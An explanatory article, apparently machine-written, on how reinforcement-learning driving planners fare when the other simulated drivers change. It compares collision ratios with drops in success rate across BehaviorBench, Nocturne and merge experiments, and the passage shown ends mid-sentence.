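# Reinforcement learning planners in unfamiliar traffic: collision rates and success rates when other drivers behave differently

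## How a planner learns from simulated traffic

A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, based on where the road and other road users are. Engineers can write a planner as a set of rules, fit one to recordings of human drivers, or train one by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) point out in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone could safely gather on real roads, so the training happens in simulators. One of their two planners went through 630 simulated years of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

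The simulator must also supply the other drivers, and their behavior affects what the planner learns. When researchers replace them with drivers who behave differently, the collision rate often rises to several times its previous value, while the success rate (the share of runs in which the vehicle reaches its goal) falls by a much smaller proportion.

Fast simulators reach their speed by leaving out cameras. They give the planner a map and a list of nearby road users, which assumes that perception is solved. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. Self-play training from images is recent. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes earlier self-play results in driving as limited to object and map inputs, and trains from pixels instead. For most of the planners discussed here, then, a crash usually results from a bad choice made with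 the other car's position and speed available, and seldom from a failure to detect the car.

### Observation, action and reward

The vehicle that the planner under test controls is called the ego vehicle. In BehaviorBench, the test suite from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), the planner's policy is a neural network that receives an observation of 1,151 numbers ten times a second: seven about the ego vehicle, eight about each of the 31 nearest road users, and seven about each of 128 pieces of road. The network assigns a probability to each of 91 actions (seven accelerations combined with thirteen steering angles) and samples one action from those probabilities. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by a tenth of a second and returns a reward, and the cycle repeats. One pass from starting position to final outcome is called an episode, or run.

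The reward can be very plain. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used three terms:

$$r = 1.0\cdot[\text{goal reached}] \;-\; 0.75\cdot[\text{collision}] \;-\; 0.75\cdot[\text{off the road}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The planner gets no reward for comfort, lane-keeping or courtesy, and the penalty for a collision is the same whoever caused it.

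Most of the policies discussed here learn through Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two steps. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then adjusts the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and the others less so. The adjustment maximises

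$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that situation, and $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.10 and worked out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. Then the updated policy collects a fresh batch.

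PPO computes the advantages only from runs in the training traffic. If edging into a gap usually worked in those runs because the car behind braked, $A_t$ is positive for edging in, and PPO uses no other information that could offset it.

### Other drivers are part of the environment

What happens after the ego vehicle acts depends on what everyone else does in the same instant. Cornelisse and colleagues accordingly treat driving as a stochastic game, in which many agents act at once on incomplete views of the scene. Write $s$ for the current state of the scene, $a$ for the ego vehicle's action, $a_-$ for the actions of all the other vehicles, and $\pi_-$ for the policies that choose them. The probability that the scene moves to state $s'$ is

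$$P_{\pi_-}(s' \mid s, a) \;=\; \sum_{a_-} T(s' \mid s, a, a_-)\;\pi_-(a_- \mid s)$$

Here $T$ describes where the cars end up, given the physics, the map, and what every car did. The state $s$ has to include the current time and anything the other drivers remember. The planner learns from $P$, which averages $T$ over the other drivers' habits, and never observes $T$ separately.

A behaviour shift is a change from $\pi_-$ to some other $\pi_-'$ while $T$, the roads and the task stay the same. Mathematically, it changes the transition probabilities the planner faces, just as a change in tyre grip would. In an invented example, the ego vehicle is merging and avoids a crash only if the car behind gives way. If drivers in training give way 95 times in 100, merging leads to a crash with probability 0.05. If the new drivers give way 60 times in 100, the same action in the same state on the same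 road leads to a crash with probability 0.40.

### The traffic agents

A traffic agent is a model that controls the other vehicles in a simulation; it supplies $\pi_-$. The commonest in planner benchmarks is a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

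$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \underbrace{a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta}\big)}_{\text{free road}} \;-\; \underbrace{a\,(s^*/s)^{2}}_{\text{braking}}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

In this formula, unlike the previous one, $a$ is a fixed maximum acceleration and $T$ is a time. The free-road part gives the car's acceleration when nobody is ahead. It equals $a$ when the car is at rest and falls to zero as the car nears its desired speed $v_0$, and the exponent $\delta$ determines how late it falls. The braking part grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap $s^*$ to the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a headway time $T$, and an extra allowance when the car is catching up with a slower one. This allowance depends on $b$, a comfortable braking rate.

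Distelzweig and colleagues set $v_0$ to 15 m/s, $s_0$ to 1 m, $T$ to 1.5 s, $a$ to 1 m/s², $b$ to 3 m/s² and $\delta$ to 4. With those values, the desired gap for a car doing 10 m/s behind another at the same speed is 16 m, and at that gap the car slows gently, at 0.2 m/s². If the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to about 30 m, so at 16 m the following car brakes at 2.8 m/s².

Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free because in an emergency it brakes harder than the bare minimum to bring the situation back under control. This property applies to a car following another in one lane, and the formula has no term for a vehicle alongside or one crossing its path. In BehaviorBench, the IDM cars also keep to lane centrelines and share one set of parameters, which makes them very predictable.

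Log replay uses no driver model. The other vehicles repeat the recorded trajectories of real ones, usually from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic scenes about nine seconds long. They move as human drivers did, but they do not respond to the ego vehicle. Charraut and colleagues describe the typical artefact, in which the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the person in the recording did and the car behind runs into it.

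SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a model that imitates recorded driving but still reacts to surrounding vehicles. Wu and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and grouped similar pieces into a vocabulary of motions. They then trained a network to predict each vehicle's next piece from its past motion, its neighbours and the map, much as a language model predicts the next word. In BehaviorBench, the model picks a piece for every vehicle, and the simulator plays out the half second before the model picks again. The model is trained to match the recordings, with no separate penalty for crashing.

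*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In the driving version by Cornelisse and colleagues, one network controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene, choosing each vehicle's actions from that vehicle's own view. The advantage, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. In the notation above, $\pi_-$ keeps changing during training and always matches the policy that is learning from it.

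Reward conditioning gives a policy its reward weights as an input, so that one network can drive in many styles. Distelzweig and colleagues trained such a network in self-play, drawing ten settings at random for each vehicle in each episode. At test time they fixed the settings to produce three kinds of driver, and a fourth kind of traffic that mixes all three in one scene. These are some of the values:

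| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which a penalty applies (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Weight of the collision penalty | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight of the road-edge penalty | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Time to collision below which a penalty applies (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. The labels describe the reward settings, and a "cautious" driver can still be hard to drive among. Distelzweig and colleagues illustrate one scene in which a cautious driver sits at the entrance to an intersection for the entire clip while crossing traffic goes by, holding up anyone behind it.

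### Closed-loop runs and how they end

An open-loop test compares a planner's proposed path with the one a human driver took in a recording, without carrying out the proposal. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the planner's action and the next observation follows from it, so small errors can build up and a bad merge can end in a crash. Even in a closed-loop test, the other vehicles may not respond to the planner. They don't respond in log replay, but they do when IDM, SMART or the learned drivers control them.

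A BehaviorBench run stops when the ego vehicle comes within two metres of its goal (at low enough speed), hits something, or leaves the road. If none of these happens before the clock runs out, the run is a timeout, usually because the vehicle waited too long. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner drives 1,000 runs and reaches the goal in 900, collides in 40, leaves the road in 10 and times out in 50. Then

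$$0.900 + 0.040 + 0.010 + 0.050 = 1$$

The success rate is 90%. If it drops by three percentage points, the combined rate of collisions, road departures and timeouts must rise by three points.

This bookkeeping works only if each run stops at its first decisive event, and some simulators don't stop there. Cornelisse and colleagues let a vehicle continue after a crash, so the same vehicle can count as having both collided and reached its goal. In their small test with goals placed behind the vehicles, the average shares for goals reached, collisions, road departures and "other" (effectively timeouts) add up to 111.9%.

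### Which collisions count as the planner's fault

Many benchmarks report only at-fault collisions, those that their rules attribute to the ego vehicle. The rules in BehaviorBench follow nuPlan, an older planning benchmark, and go by the geometry at the moment of contact:

- If the ego vehicle is standing still (below 0.1 m/s), it is not at fault.
- If the other vehicle is standing still and the ego vehicle drives into it, the ego vehicle is at fault.
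- If the other vehicle is ahead, within a 60-degree cone, and the ego vehicle is closing on it at more than 0.5 m/s, the ego vehicle is at fault.
- If the contact comes from the side or from behind, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes, meaning that it overlapped at least two lanes and was drifting sideways by more than 0.3 m.
- Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is always the ego vehicle's fault.

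In the version that Charraut and colleagues implemented, occupying more than one lane is enough for blame, whether or not the planner was drifting sideways. None of these rules depends on what led up to the contact, so a planner that brakes to a halt for no reason and gets hit from behind is not blamed.

The convention also means that the published percentages don't add up to 100%. If the planner were at fault in 25 of the 40 hypothetical collisions, a results table would show 90.0% goals, 2.5% at-fault collisions and 1.0% road departures, a total of 93.5%. The missing 6.5% consists of the 50 timeouts and the 15 collisions that count as someone else's fault under the rules.

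Whether a study counts all collisions or only at-fault ones can also change a comparison between planners. Charraut and colleagues tested several planners against log replay, including a lightly tuned PPO policy and a planner that drives the ego vehicle by the IDM formula. PPO collided in 7.81% of runs and IDM in 7.50%, but the rates for at-fault collisions were 5.57% for PPO and 3.25% for IDM. Part of the difference is probably the rear-end artefact of replayed traffic, since the IDM planner covered less ground than the PPO policy and a slower car gets hit from behind more often.

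## What happens when the traffic is replaced

The most direct test of a behaviour shift changes only the model that controls the other cars, keeping the trained policy, the roads and the starting positions the same. In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues ran one planner through the same 1,000 scenes with each of eight kinds of traffic, then repeated the test on a second set of 1,000 easier scenes.

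### The scenes and the planner

Both sets come from the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The easier one, Random1k, is a uniform sample. For the harder one, Interactive1k, Distelzweig and colleagues gave every scene a score and kept the 1,000 highest:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda \sum_i w_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

Each $c_i$ measures one thing that makes a scene difficult, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value beyond which it adds nothing to the score. The heaviest component, with a weight of 0.30, counts the vehicles whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's recorded path, up to four. Moments with a time to collision under three seconds have a weight of 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is split among changes of speed and steering near other vehicles, the number of vehicles within 40 metres, and the distance to the goal. The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if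 the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise. Two crossing paths therefore add 0.15 to the score of a left turn and 0.075 to that of a straight drive.

Because of this selection, a collision rate on Interactive1k is no estimate of the rate in average driving. Random1k comes closer.

The planner learned by PPO in self-play, with a reward based only on reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Training took roughly 20 hours on eight graphics processors and covered 100 billion agent steps, or about 317 years of driving at a tenth of a second per step. In the test, the planner controls only the ego vehicle. One of the eight traffic models controls the other cars, and pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so who goes first at a junction depends entirely on how the drivers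 behave.

### Results for the plain PPO planner

The first row below shows the training condition, in which every other car ran a copy of the planner's policy. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Other drivers | Interactive: at-fault collision | Interactive: off road | Interactive: goal | Random: at-fault collision | Random: off road | Random: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own kind (PPO) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
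| IDM | 4.0 | 0.4 | 80.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 92.2 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 0.4 | 81.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 89.0 |
| Log replay | 21.2 | 0.8 | 63.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 82.0 |
| Aggressive | 3.6 | 1.0 | 79.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 91.1 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 86.8 |
| Cautious | 5.1 | 2.3 | 69.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 83.8 |
| Mixed | 5.0 | 1.3 | 73.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 86.8 |

The planner was at fault in five collisions in 1,000 interactive scenes when the other cars were copies of itself, and in 40 when they were IDM cars. IDM cars are about the most predictable drivers in the benchmark, so erratic traffic can't explain the increase. The planner was at fault more often because it had never driven among cars of this kind.

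Among the traffic models that react to the ego vehicle, SMART comes closest to human driving. Distelzweig and colleagues rated each traffic model with the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated motion with recordings. On the interactive scenes, the recordings score 0.80, SMART 0.74 and IDM 0.67. The plain PPO policy scores 0.64, the lowest of all the traffic models, so the planner trained in the least human-like traffic in the test. The planner's at-fault rate of 4.6% in SMART traffic is probably the benchmark's best indication of how it would perform among people who react to it.

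The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers resemble the planner more closely. They too learned by PPO in self-play, in the same simulator, yet they raise the at-fault rate on the interactive set to between 3.6% and 5.1%. On both sets, the planner collides least and reaches its goal most often among aggressive drivers, and does worst on both measures among cautious ones. The rewards may explain this ordering. The planner trained with a collision weight of 0.5 and no penalty for speeding, tailgating or discomfort. The aggressive setting is the most similar of the three, with a light collision penalty, a high speed threshold and no penalty for discomfort. Cautious drivers do things that copies of the planner presumably seldom did. In one scene that Distelzweig and colleagues illustrate, a cautious driver waiting at an intersection reverses to make room for an aggressive one turning across its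 path.

Road departures also increase, from 0.2% among copies of the planner to 2.3% among cautious drivers on the interactive set. The road layout is the same in both cases, so the extra departures must come from how the planner responds to the other cars. For example, it may be swerving around cars that stop unexpectedly.

Log replay produces by far the worst figures. Replayed cars can run into the ego vehicle from behind, but those collisions can't account for most of the 21.2%, because the fault rules usually excuse the ego vehicle for them. Replayed cars also don't brake when the planner pulls out in front of them. The recorded drivers were responding to traffic lights that the planner can't observe, so a car that had a green light in the recording goes through the junction whatever the ego vehicle does. Log replay therefore combines unfamiliar behaviour with a complete absence of cooperation,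 and the other planners on the benchmark also cause more collisions in it than among PPO cars.

The percentages in the table appear to come from a single training run. Distelzweig and colleagues trained the planner three times with different random seeds, but they give three-run averages only for a combined score. That score is zero if the planner has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise grades comfort and lane-keeping. In IDM traffic on the interactive set, the three-run mean is 45.08 (standard deviation 2.60), but the detailed results list 47.79. The detailed score is above the three-run mean for all eight kinds of traffic on that set, so the tabulated run was probably slightly lucky.

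The decline does not depend on that run. The three-run mean falls from 59.45 among copies to 45.08 among IDM cars, a drop more than five times the larger standard deviation. Because the score combines collisions and timeouts, it can't be used to confirm the collision figures separately, but the at-fault rate stayed about ten times as high in IDM traffic as in PPO traffic throughout the planner's training.

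### An earlier experiment with replayed drivers

The same effect had appeared two years earlier in a smaller experiment. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained PPO policies on 200 Waymo scenes in Nocturne, a two-dimensional driving simulator. Their reward was even simpler than BehaviorBench's. A vehicle earned 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. If it collided or left the road, it was removed from the scene and could no longer earn the reward.

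The researchers trained one policy in self-play and another in log replay, where it controlled a single randomly chosen vehicle at a time. They then tested each policy in both self-play and log replay, on the 200 training scenes and on 10,000 new ones. In the self-play test, copies of the policy drove every car. These figures include all collisions, whoever caused them.

| Trained in | Tested on | Other drivers in the test | Goal (%) | Off road (%) | Collision (%) |
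|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Training scenes | Copies | 93.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Self-play | Training scenes | Log replay | 72.8 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Self-play | New scenes | Copies | 85.7 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Self-play | New scenes | Log replay | 67.4 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| Log replay | Training scenes | Copies | 83.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Log replay | Training scenes | Log replay | 81.1 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| Log replay | New scenes | Copies | 77.5 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
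| Log replay | New scenes | Log replay | 71.7 | 10.3 | 19.5 |

Changing the other drivers raised the collision rate of the policy trained in self-play more than changing the scenes did. The rate rose by 5.0 percentage points in new scenes where copies of the policy still drove the other cars, and by 20.2 points in the training scenes with replayed drivers instead of copies.

When copies of the policy trained in log replay replaced the replayed drivers, its collision rate on the training scenes fell from 12.6% to 10.6%, although it had never trained with copies. Unfamiliar traffic therefore does not always increase collisions, and replayed cars are hard to drive among even for a policy that has trained with them. Training with them still helped considerably. In log replay on the training scenes, this policy collided about half as often as the one trained in self-play (12.6% against 24.2%).

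The collisions are also unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. More than 70% of the vehicle trajectories in the dataset cross no other vehicle's path. When a vehicle's path did cross at least one other, the self-play policy collided in 40% to 65% of cases in log replay. The same policy would have had a much lower average collision rate on a dataset with more empty roads.

In log replay, a policy that anticipates other drivers well can still have an accident if the other car never responds to it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's argument that swapping the drivers in identical scenes isolates the errors that come from failing to anticipate what others will do is therefore too strong for log replay. They later describe replayed drivers as an imperfect stand-in for human ones because they don't respond.

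### Policies that lost less

In some experiments, changing the other drivers caused few or no collisions. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) studies a car merging from a ramp into a single lane with eight other cars. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. Its reward favours a speed near 15 m/s, gentle acceleration, long times to collision, and arriving at the merge point well before or well after any other car.

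They trained one shared network for all nine cars by treating the merge as a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever one driver alone changes policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's expected reward. Training can then improve this one function instead of nine competing objectives. In theory, training ends at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no driver can gain by being the only one to change policy.

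Yan and Liu tested the result in 500 scenarios with three kinds of driver in the target lane: equilibrium drivers using the trained policy, IDM drivers, and drivers who never change speed. The figures are averages over five training runs. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a high value means a rough ride.

| Drivers in the target lane | Collisions per 500 runs | Mean speed of ego vehicle (m/s) | Mean smallest gap (m) | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
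|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 0.25 |
| IDM | 0 | 5.7 | 13.6 | 2.26 |
| Constant speed | 15.4 | 1.8 | 25.8 | 0.04 |

The switch to IDM drivers caused no collisions, but the ego vehicle drove about half as fast, its smallest gap shrank to a third, and its jerk rose ninefold. A results table with only collisions and completed merges would have shown no change. Among constant-speed drivers, the collision rate rose to 3.1% and the ego vehicle slowed to 1.8 m/s, or about 55 metres in half a minute. Even so, dense traffic never kept it from passing the merge point in any of the three conditions.

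For comparison, Yan and Liu trained an ordinary reinforcement learning policy in traffic made up only of IDM cars. It had no collisions among equilibrium drivers, which were absent from its training, and 15.6 per 500 runs among constant-speed drivers, practically the same as the game-trained policy. The two policies differed in recorded traffic from Interstate 80, where the policy trained with IDM cars collided in 3.6 of 100 merges on average and the game-trained policy in none. However, 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish a collision rate of zero from a rate of 1%.

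Much of this resilience probably comes from the narrow task. The ego vehicle has only one conflict point and cannot cause a collision by steering. It is also rewarded at every step for distance from other cars, whereas the plain PPO planner in BehaviorBench got no reward for keeping a margin and was penalized only if it hit something.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change in traffic in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, then trains it further in self-play on another city's map, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy. They ran this training five times with different random seeds. Separate self-play runs can settle on incompatible conventions, for example about who yields at a junction, so the researchers put an ego vehicle from one run among cars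 from another, a test known as cross-play.

Wang and colleagues compared self-play, in which a policy drives with partners from its own training run, with cross-play, in which the partners come from other runs. At 48 saved stages of training across three pairs of cities, the success rate was never more than half a percentage point lower in cross-play. The most successful policy that moved from Boston to Singapore had a success rate of 94.3% with both kinds of partner. The most successful one that moved from Singapore to Boston had a success rate of 88.5% in self-play and 88.2% in cross-play.

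The cross-play result is weaker evidence about collisions than it looks, because Wang and colleagues report no collision rates for cross-play. In self-play after the move from Boston to Singapore, only 0.7% of runs failed with a collision, while 6.5% timed out. If collisions had been 50% more frequent in cross-play, the success rate would have dropped by about a third of a percentage point, which is less than the usual variation between seeds. The partners were also similar, since all five training runs had the same starting policy, the same reward and the same pull towards human-like driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the good cross-play results to this shared background.

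The success rate of NOMAD's policies fell in log replay for all three pairs of cities. The paper describes the differences as slight, but it shows them only in plots and doesn't report collision rates. It attributes the drop to the policies having learned conventions that replayed drivers don't follow. For example, a merge that works in self-play because the next car makes room will fail in log replay, where that car can't respond.

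### A stress test that belongs elsewhere

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (June 2026), Yan, Cui and colleagues report that their planner's collision rate rose from 0.00% in normal three-lane traffic to 13.4% in what they call adversarial traffic. The planner pairs learned policies with a check that rejects any action that would break a safe following distance. To produce the adversarial traffic, they programmed cars in the neighbouring lane to force a lane change once the planner's car came within a trigger distance. The probability was 1 in 9 for aggressive cars and 1 in 27 for cautious ones, and each car did this at most once per run.

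The 13.4% is therefore the collision rate when some neighbours deliberately cut in at close range, not when drivers merely have different habits from those in training. Yan and colleagues give no success rate for this test and don't make clear whether training had already included such cut-ins. The figure shows that a distance check doesn't fully protect against a hostile manoeuvre, but it can't be compared with the BehaviorBench or Nocturne results.

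### The changes in ratios and in points

The collision ratio is the collision rate in new traffic divided by the collision rate in training traffic. The table compares this ratio with the changes in percentage points for the planners trained in self-play. BehaviorBench counts only at-fault collisions, while Nocturne counts all collisions.

| Test | Collision ratio | Rise in collision rate (points) | Fall in goal rate (points) | Fall in goal rate (relative) |
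|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorBench interactive, IDM | 8.0 | 3.5 | 16.7 | 17% |
| BehaviorBench interactive, SMART | 9.2 | 4.1 | 15.4 | 16% |
| BehaviorBench interactive, log replay | 42.4 | 20.7 | 33.2 | 34% |
| BehaviorBench random, IDM | 4.7 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 6% |
| BehaviorBench random, SMART | 5.7 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 9% |
| BehaviorBench random, log replay | 31.7 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 16% |
| Nocturne training scenes, log replay | 6.1 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 22% |
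| Nocturne new scenes, log replay | 3.1 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 21% |

In relative terms, collisions rose faster than success fell on both benchmarks. BehaviorBench has seven kinds of unfamiliar traffic on each of two sets of scenes, and the at-fault collision rate at least tripled in all 14 cases. It also at least tripled in both Nocturne tests. The goal rate never fell by much more than a third of its value.

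The claim does not hold when the changes are measured in percentage points. In all 14 BehaviorBench cases, the goal rate fell by 1.6 to 11.5 times as many points as the at-fault collision rate rose. In Nocturne, the two changes were within half a point of each other. The merging policy among constant-speed drivers has no collision ratio because its baseline collision rate was zero, but that rate rose by 3.1 points.

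The ratios are also imprecise because the baseline counts are small, so they show only that the planner caused roughly "several times as many" collisions. The ratio of 8.0 for IDM traffic compares 40 collisions with five in traffic made up of similar planners. If the planner had been at fault in three of those baseline collisions instead of five, the ratio would be about 13, and with eight it would be 5. On the random set, the baseline is three collisions in 1,000 runs.

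## Why a small loss of success can multiply the collision rate

In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the plain PPO planner drove among copies of itself. It reached its goal in 969 of 1,000 runs and was at fault in five collisions. If new traffic turned one of those successes into an at-fault collision, at-fault collisions would rise by 20%, from five to six, and successes would fall by 0.1%, from 969 to 968. Both rates would change by 0.1 percentage points, but the relative changes differ because successes were about 194 times as common as at-fault collisions.

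The same holds for any number of runs. Write $c$ for the collision rate, $g$ for the goal rate and $m$ for the share of all runs that switch from success to collision. Then

$$c \;\to\; c\,(1 + m/c), \qquad g \;\to\; g\,(1 - m/g)$$

and the relative change in collisions is $g/c$ times as large as the relative change in success.

Among IDM cars, the planner's at-fault collisions rose eightfold, from five to 40, while its successes fell from 969 to 802. An eightfold drop in successes would have left 121.

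When collisions are this rare, one more is enough to make them rise faster, in relative terms, than success falls. Going from five collisions to six would have been a 20% rise, compared with the 17% fall in success, even if the other 166 lost successes had been harmless timeouts. At-fault collisions account for 3.5 of the 16.7 percentage points of lost success, and road departures for 0.2. The other 13.0 points are timeouts and collisions that are not the planner's fault under the rules.

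Medical statisticians also choose between ratio measures and difference measures, as *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) explains. Estimating how many extra crashes a fleet would cause requires the difference, but the ratio tends to carry over better from one setting to another. Cochrane (2022), an organisation that reviews medical evidence, teaches that ratios vary less than differences across patient populations. The same is true of BehaviorBench's two sets of scenes. For all seven kinds of unfamiliar traffic, the collision ratio differed less between the two sets than the rise in points did. In IDM traffic, for example, the rise in points was 3.2 times as large on the interactive set as on the random set, while the ratio was 1.7 times as large.

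### Comparing collisions with failures

Cochrane also warns that a ratio can change greatly depending on whether one counts the good outcome or the bad one. For example, the planner succeeded 0.83 times as often in IDM traffic as among copies of itself, but failed 6.4 times as often (198 runs against 31). Since a collision is a bad outcome, it is fairer to compare the collision ratio with the failure ratio, which is the share of runs that miss the goal in new traffic divided by the same share in training traffic.

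A simple identity connects the two. In BehaviorBench an at-fault collision ends the run, so every such collision is also a failure. Let $f$ be the failure rate and $s$ the share of failures that are at-fault collisions, so that $c = f s$. With primes for the new traffic,

$$\frac{c'}{c} \;=\; \frac{f'}{f} \times \frac{s'}{s}$$

The first factor is the failure ratio, and the second is the ratio by which the share of failures that are collisions changed. That share rose from 5 in 31 (16%) to 40 in 198 (20%) in IDM traffic, so the collision ratio of 8.0 is 6.4 × 1.25. In log replay it rose from the same 16% to 212 in 363 (58%), so the collision ratio of 42.4 is 11.7 × 3.6.

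If at-fault collisions had made up the same share of failures as they did among copies of the planner, it would have had about 32 of them in IDM traffic instead of 40, and about 59 in log replay instead of 212. The increase in IDM traffic is mostly due to the planner failing more often, but in log replay it is mostly because a larger share of the failures were at-fault collisions.

The table gives the same calculation for every kind of unfamiliar traffic, based on the outcome rates that Distelzweig and colleagues report.

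| Other drivers | Interactive: collision ratio | Interactive: failure ratio | Interactive: change in collision share | Random: collision ratio | Random: failure ratio | Random: change in collision share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.25 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.20 |
| SMART | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 1.03 |
| Log replay | 42.4 | 11.7 | 3.62 | 31.7 | 9.0 | 3.52 |
| Aggressive | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.08 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
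| Normal | 10.0 | 8.5 | 1.18 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 0.86 |
| Cautious | 10.2 | 9.8 | 1.04 | 11.0 | 8.1 | 1.36 |
| Mixed | 10.0 | 8.6 | 1.16 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 1.06 |

On the interactive set, the collision ratio exceeds the failure ratio in all seven cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven share the same baseline of five collisions. If one of the planner's 26 other failures among copies had been an at-fault collision, the collision ratio would have been below the failure ratio in four of the seven cases (aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed). On the random set, the collision ratio is below the failure ratio for aggressive and normal traffic, but it would have been above it in both cases if there had been two baseline collisions instead of three.

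The baseline share is very uncertain, since five collisions in 31 failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%. On the interactive set, the shares for all the traffic models that react to the planner lie between 17% and 25%, well inside that range. Only log replay is clearly outside it, and the same is true on the random set. So there is good evidence that the planner fails more often among unfamiliar drivers who react to it, but no good evidence that its failures there are more likely to be collisions.

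The ranking changes in some kinds of traffic when odds ratios are used. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio describes the same change whether one counts successes or failures. In IDM traffic, the odds of an at-fault collision rose 8.3-fold and the odds of failure 7.7-fold. Among cautious drivers, the odds of a collision rose 10.7-fold and the odds of failure 13.7-fold. This reverses the order in the table, as also happens in aggressive, normal and mixed traffic. Because the order depends on which of two reasonable ratios is used, the gap is too small to support a theory.

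In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's Nocturne experiment, collisions made up about 61% of the self-play policy's failures when copies of the policy drove the other cars in the training scenes, and about 89% under log replay. The collision rate rose 6.1-fold because failures became about 4.1 times as common and the share of them that were collisions grew about 1.5-fold. These figures are approximate because the published outcomes add up to slightly more than 100%. Since most failures were collisions in both conditions, the collision rate rose by about as many percentage points as the success rate fell.

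### Why a small change in traffic can still mean a large ratio

Could one predict the collision ratio by measuring how much the new drivers differ from the old ones? A standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

$$d(P, Q) = \max_A \,\lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of complete runs in training traffic and $Q$ the distribution in new traffic. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under $P$ and $Q$. Reaching the goal and having an at-fault collision are both events, so neither rate can change by more than $d$.

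Suppose $d$ is 0.04. A success rate of 96.9% then can't fall below 92.9%, a relative loss of about 4%. A collision rate of 0.5% can fall to zero or rise to 4.5%, a ninefold increase. The limit in percentage points is the same for both outcomes, but it barely restricts the ratio for the rare one. In the IDM test, success fell by 16.7 points, so $d$ must have been at least 0.167. A distance of 0.167 would allow an at-fault collision rate of up to 17.2%, or 34 times the baseline. The measured rate was 8 times the baseline.

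It is no easier to start from the drivers' policies. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) includes a bound on how much an agent's expected reward can change when the policies around it change. If the agent's own policy and the physics stay fixed, the bound reduces to

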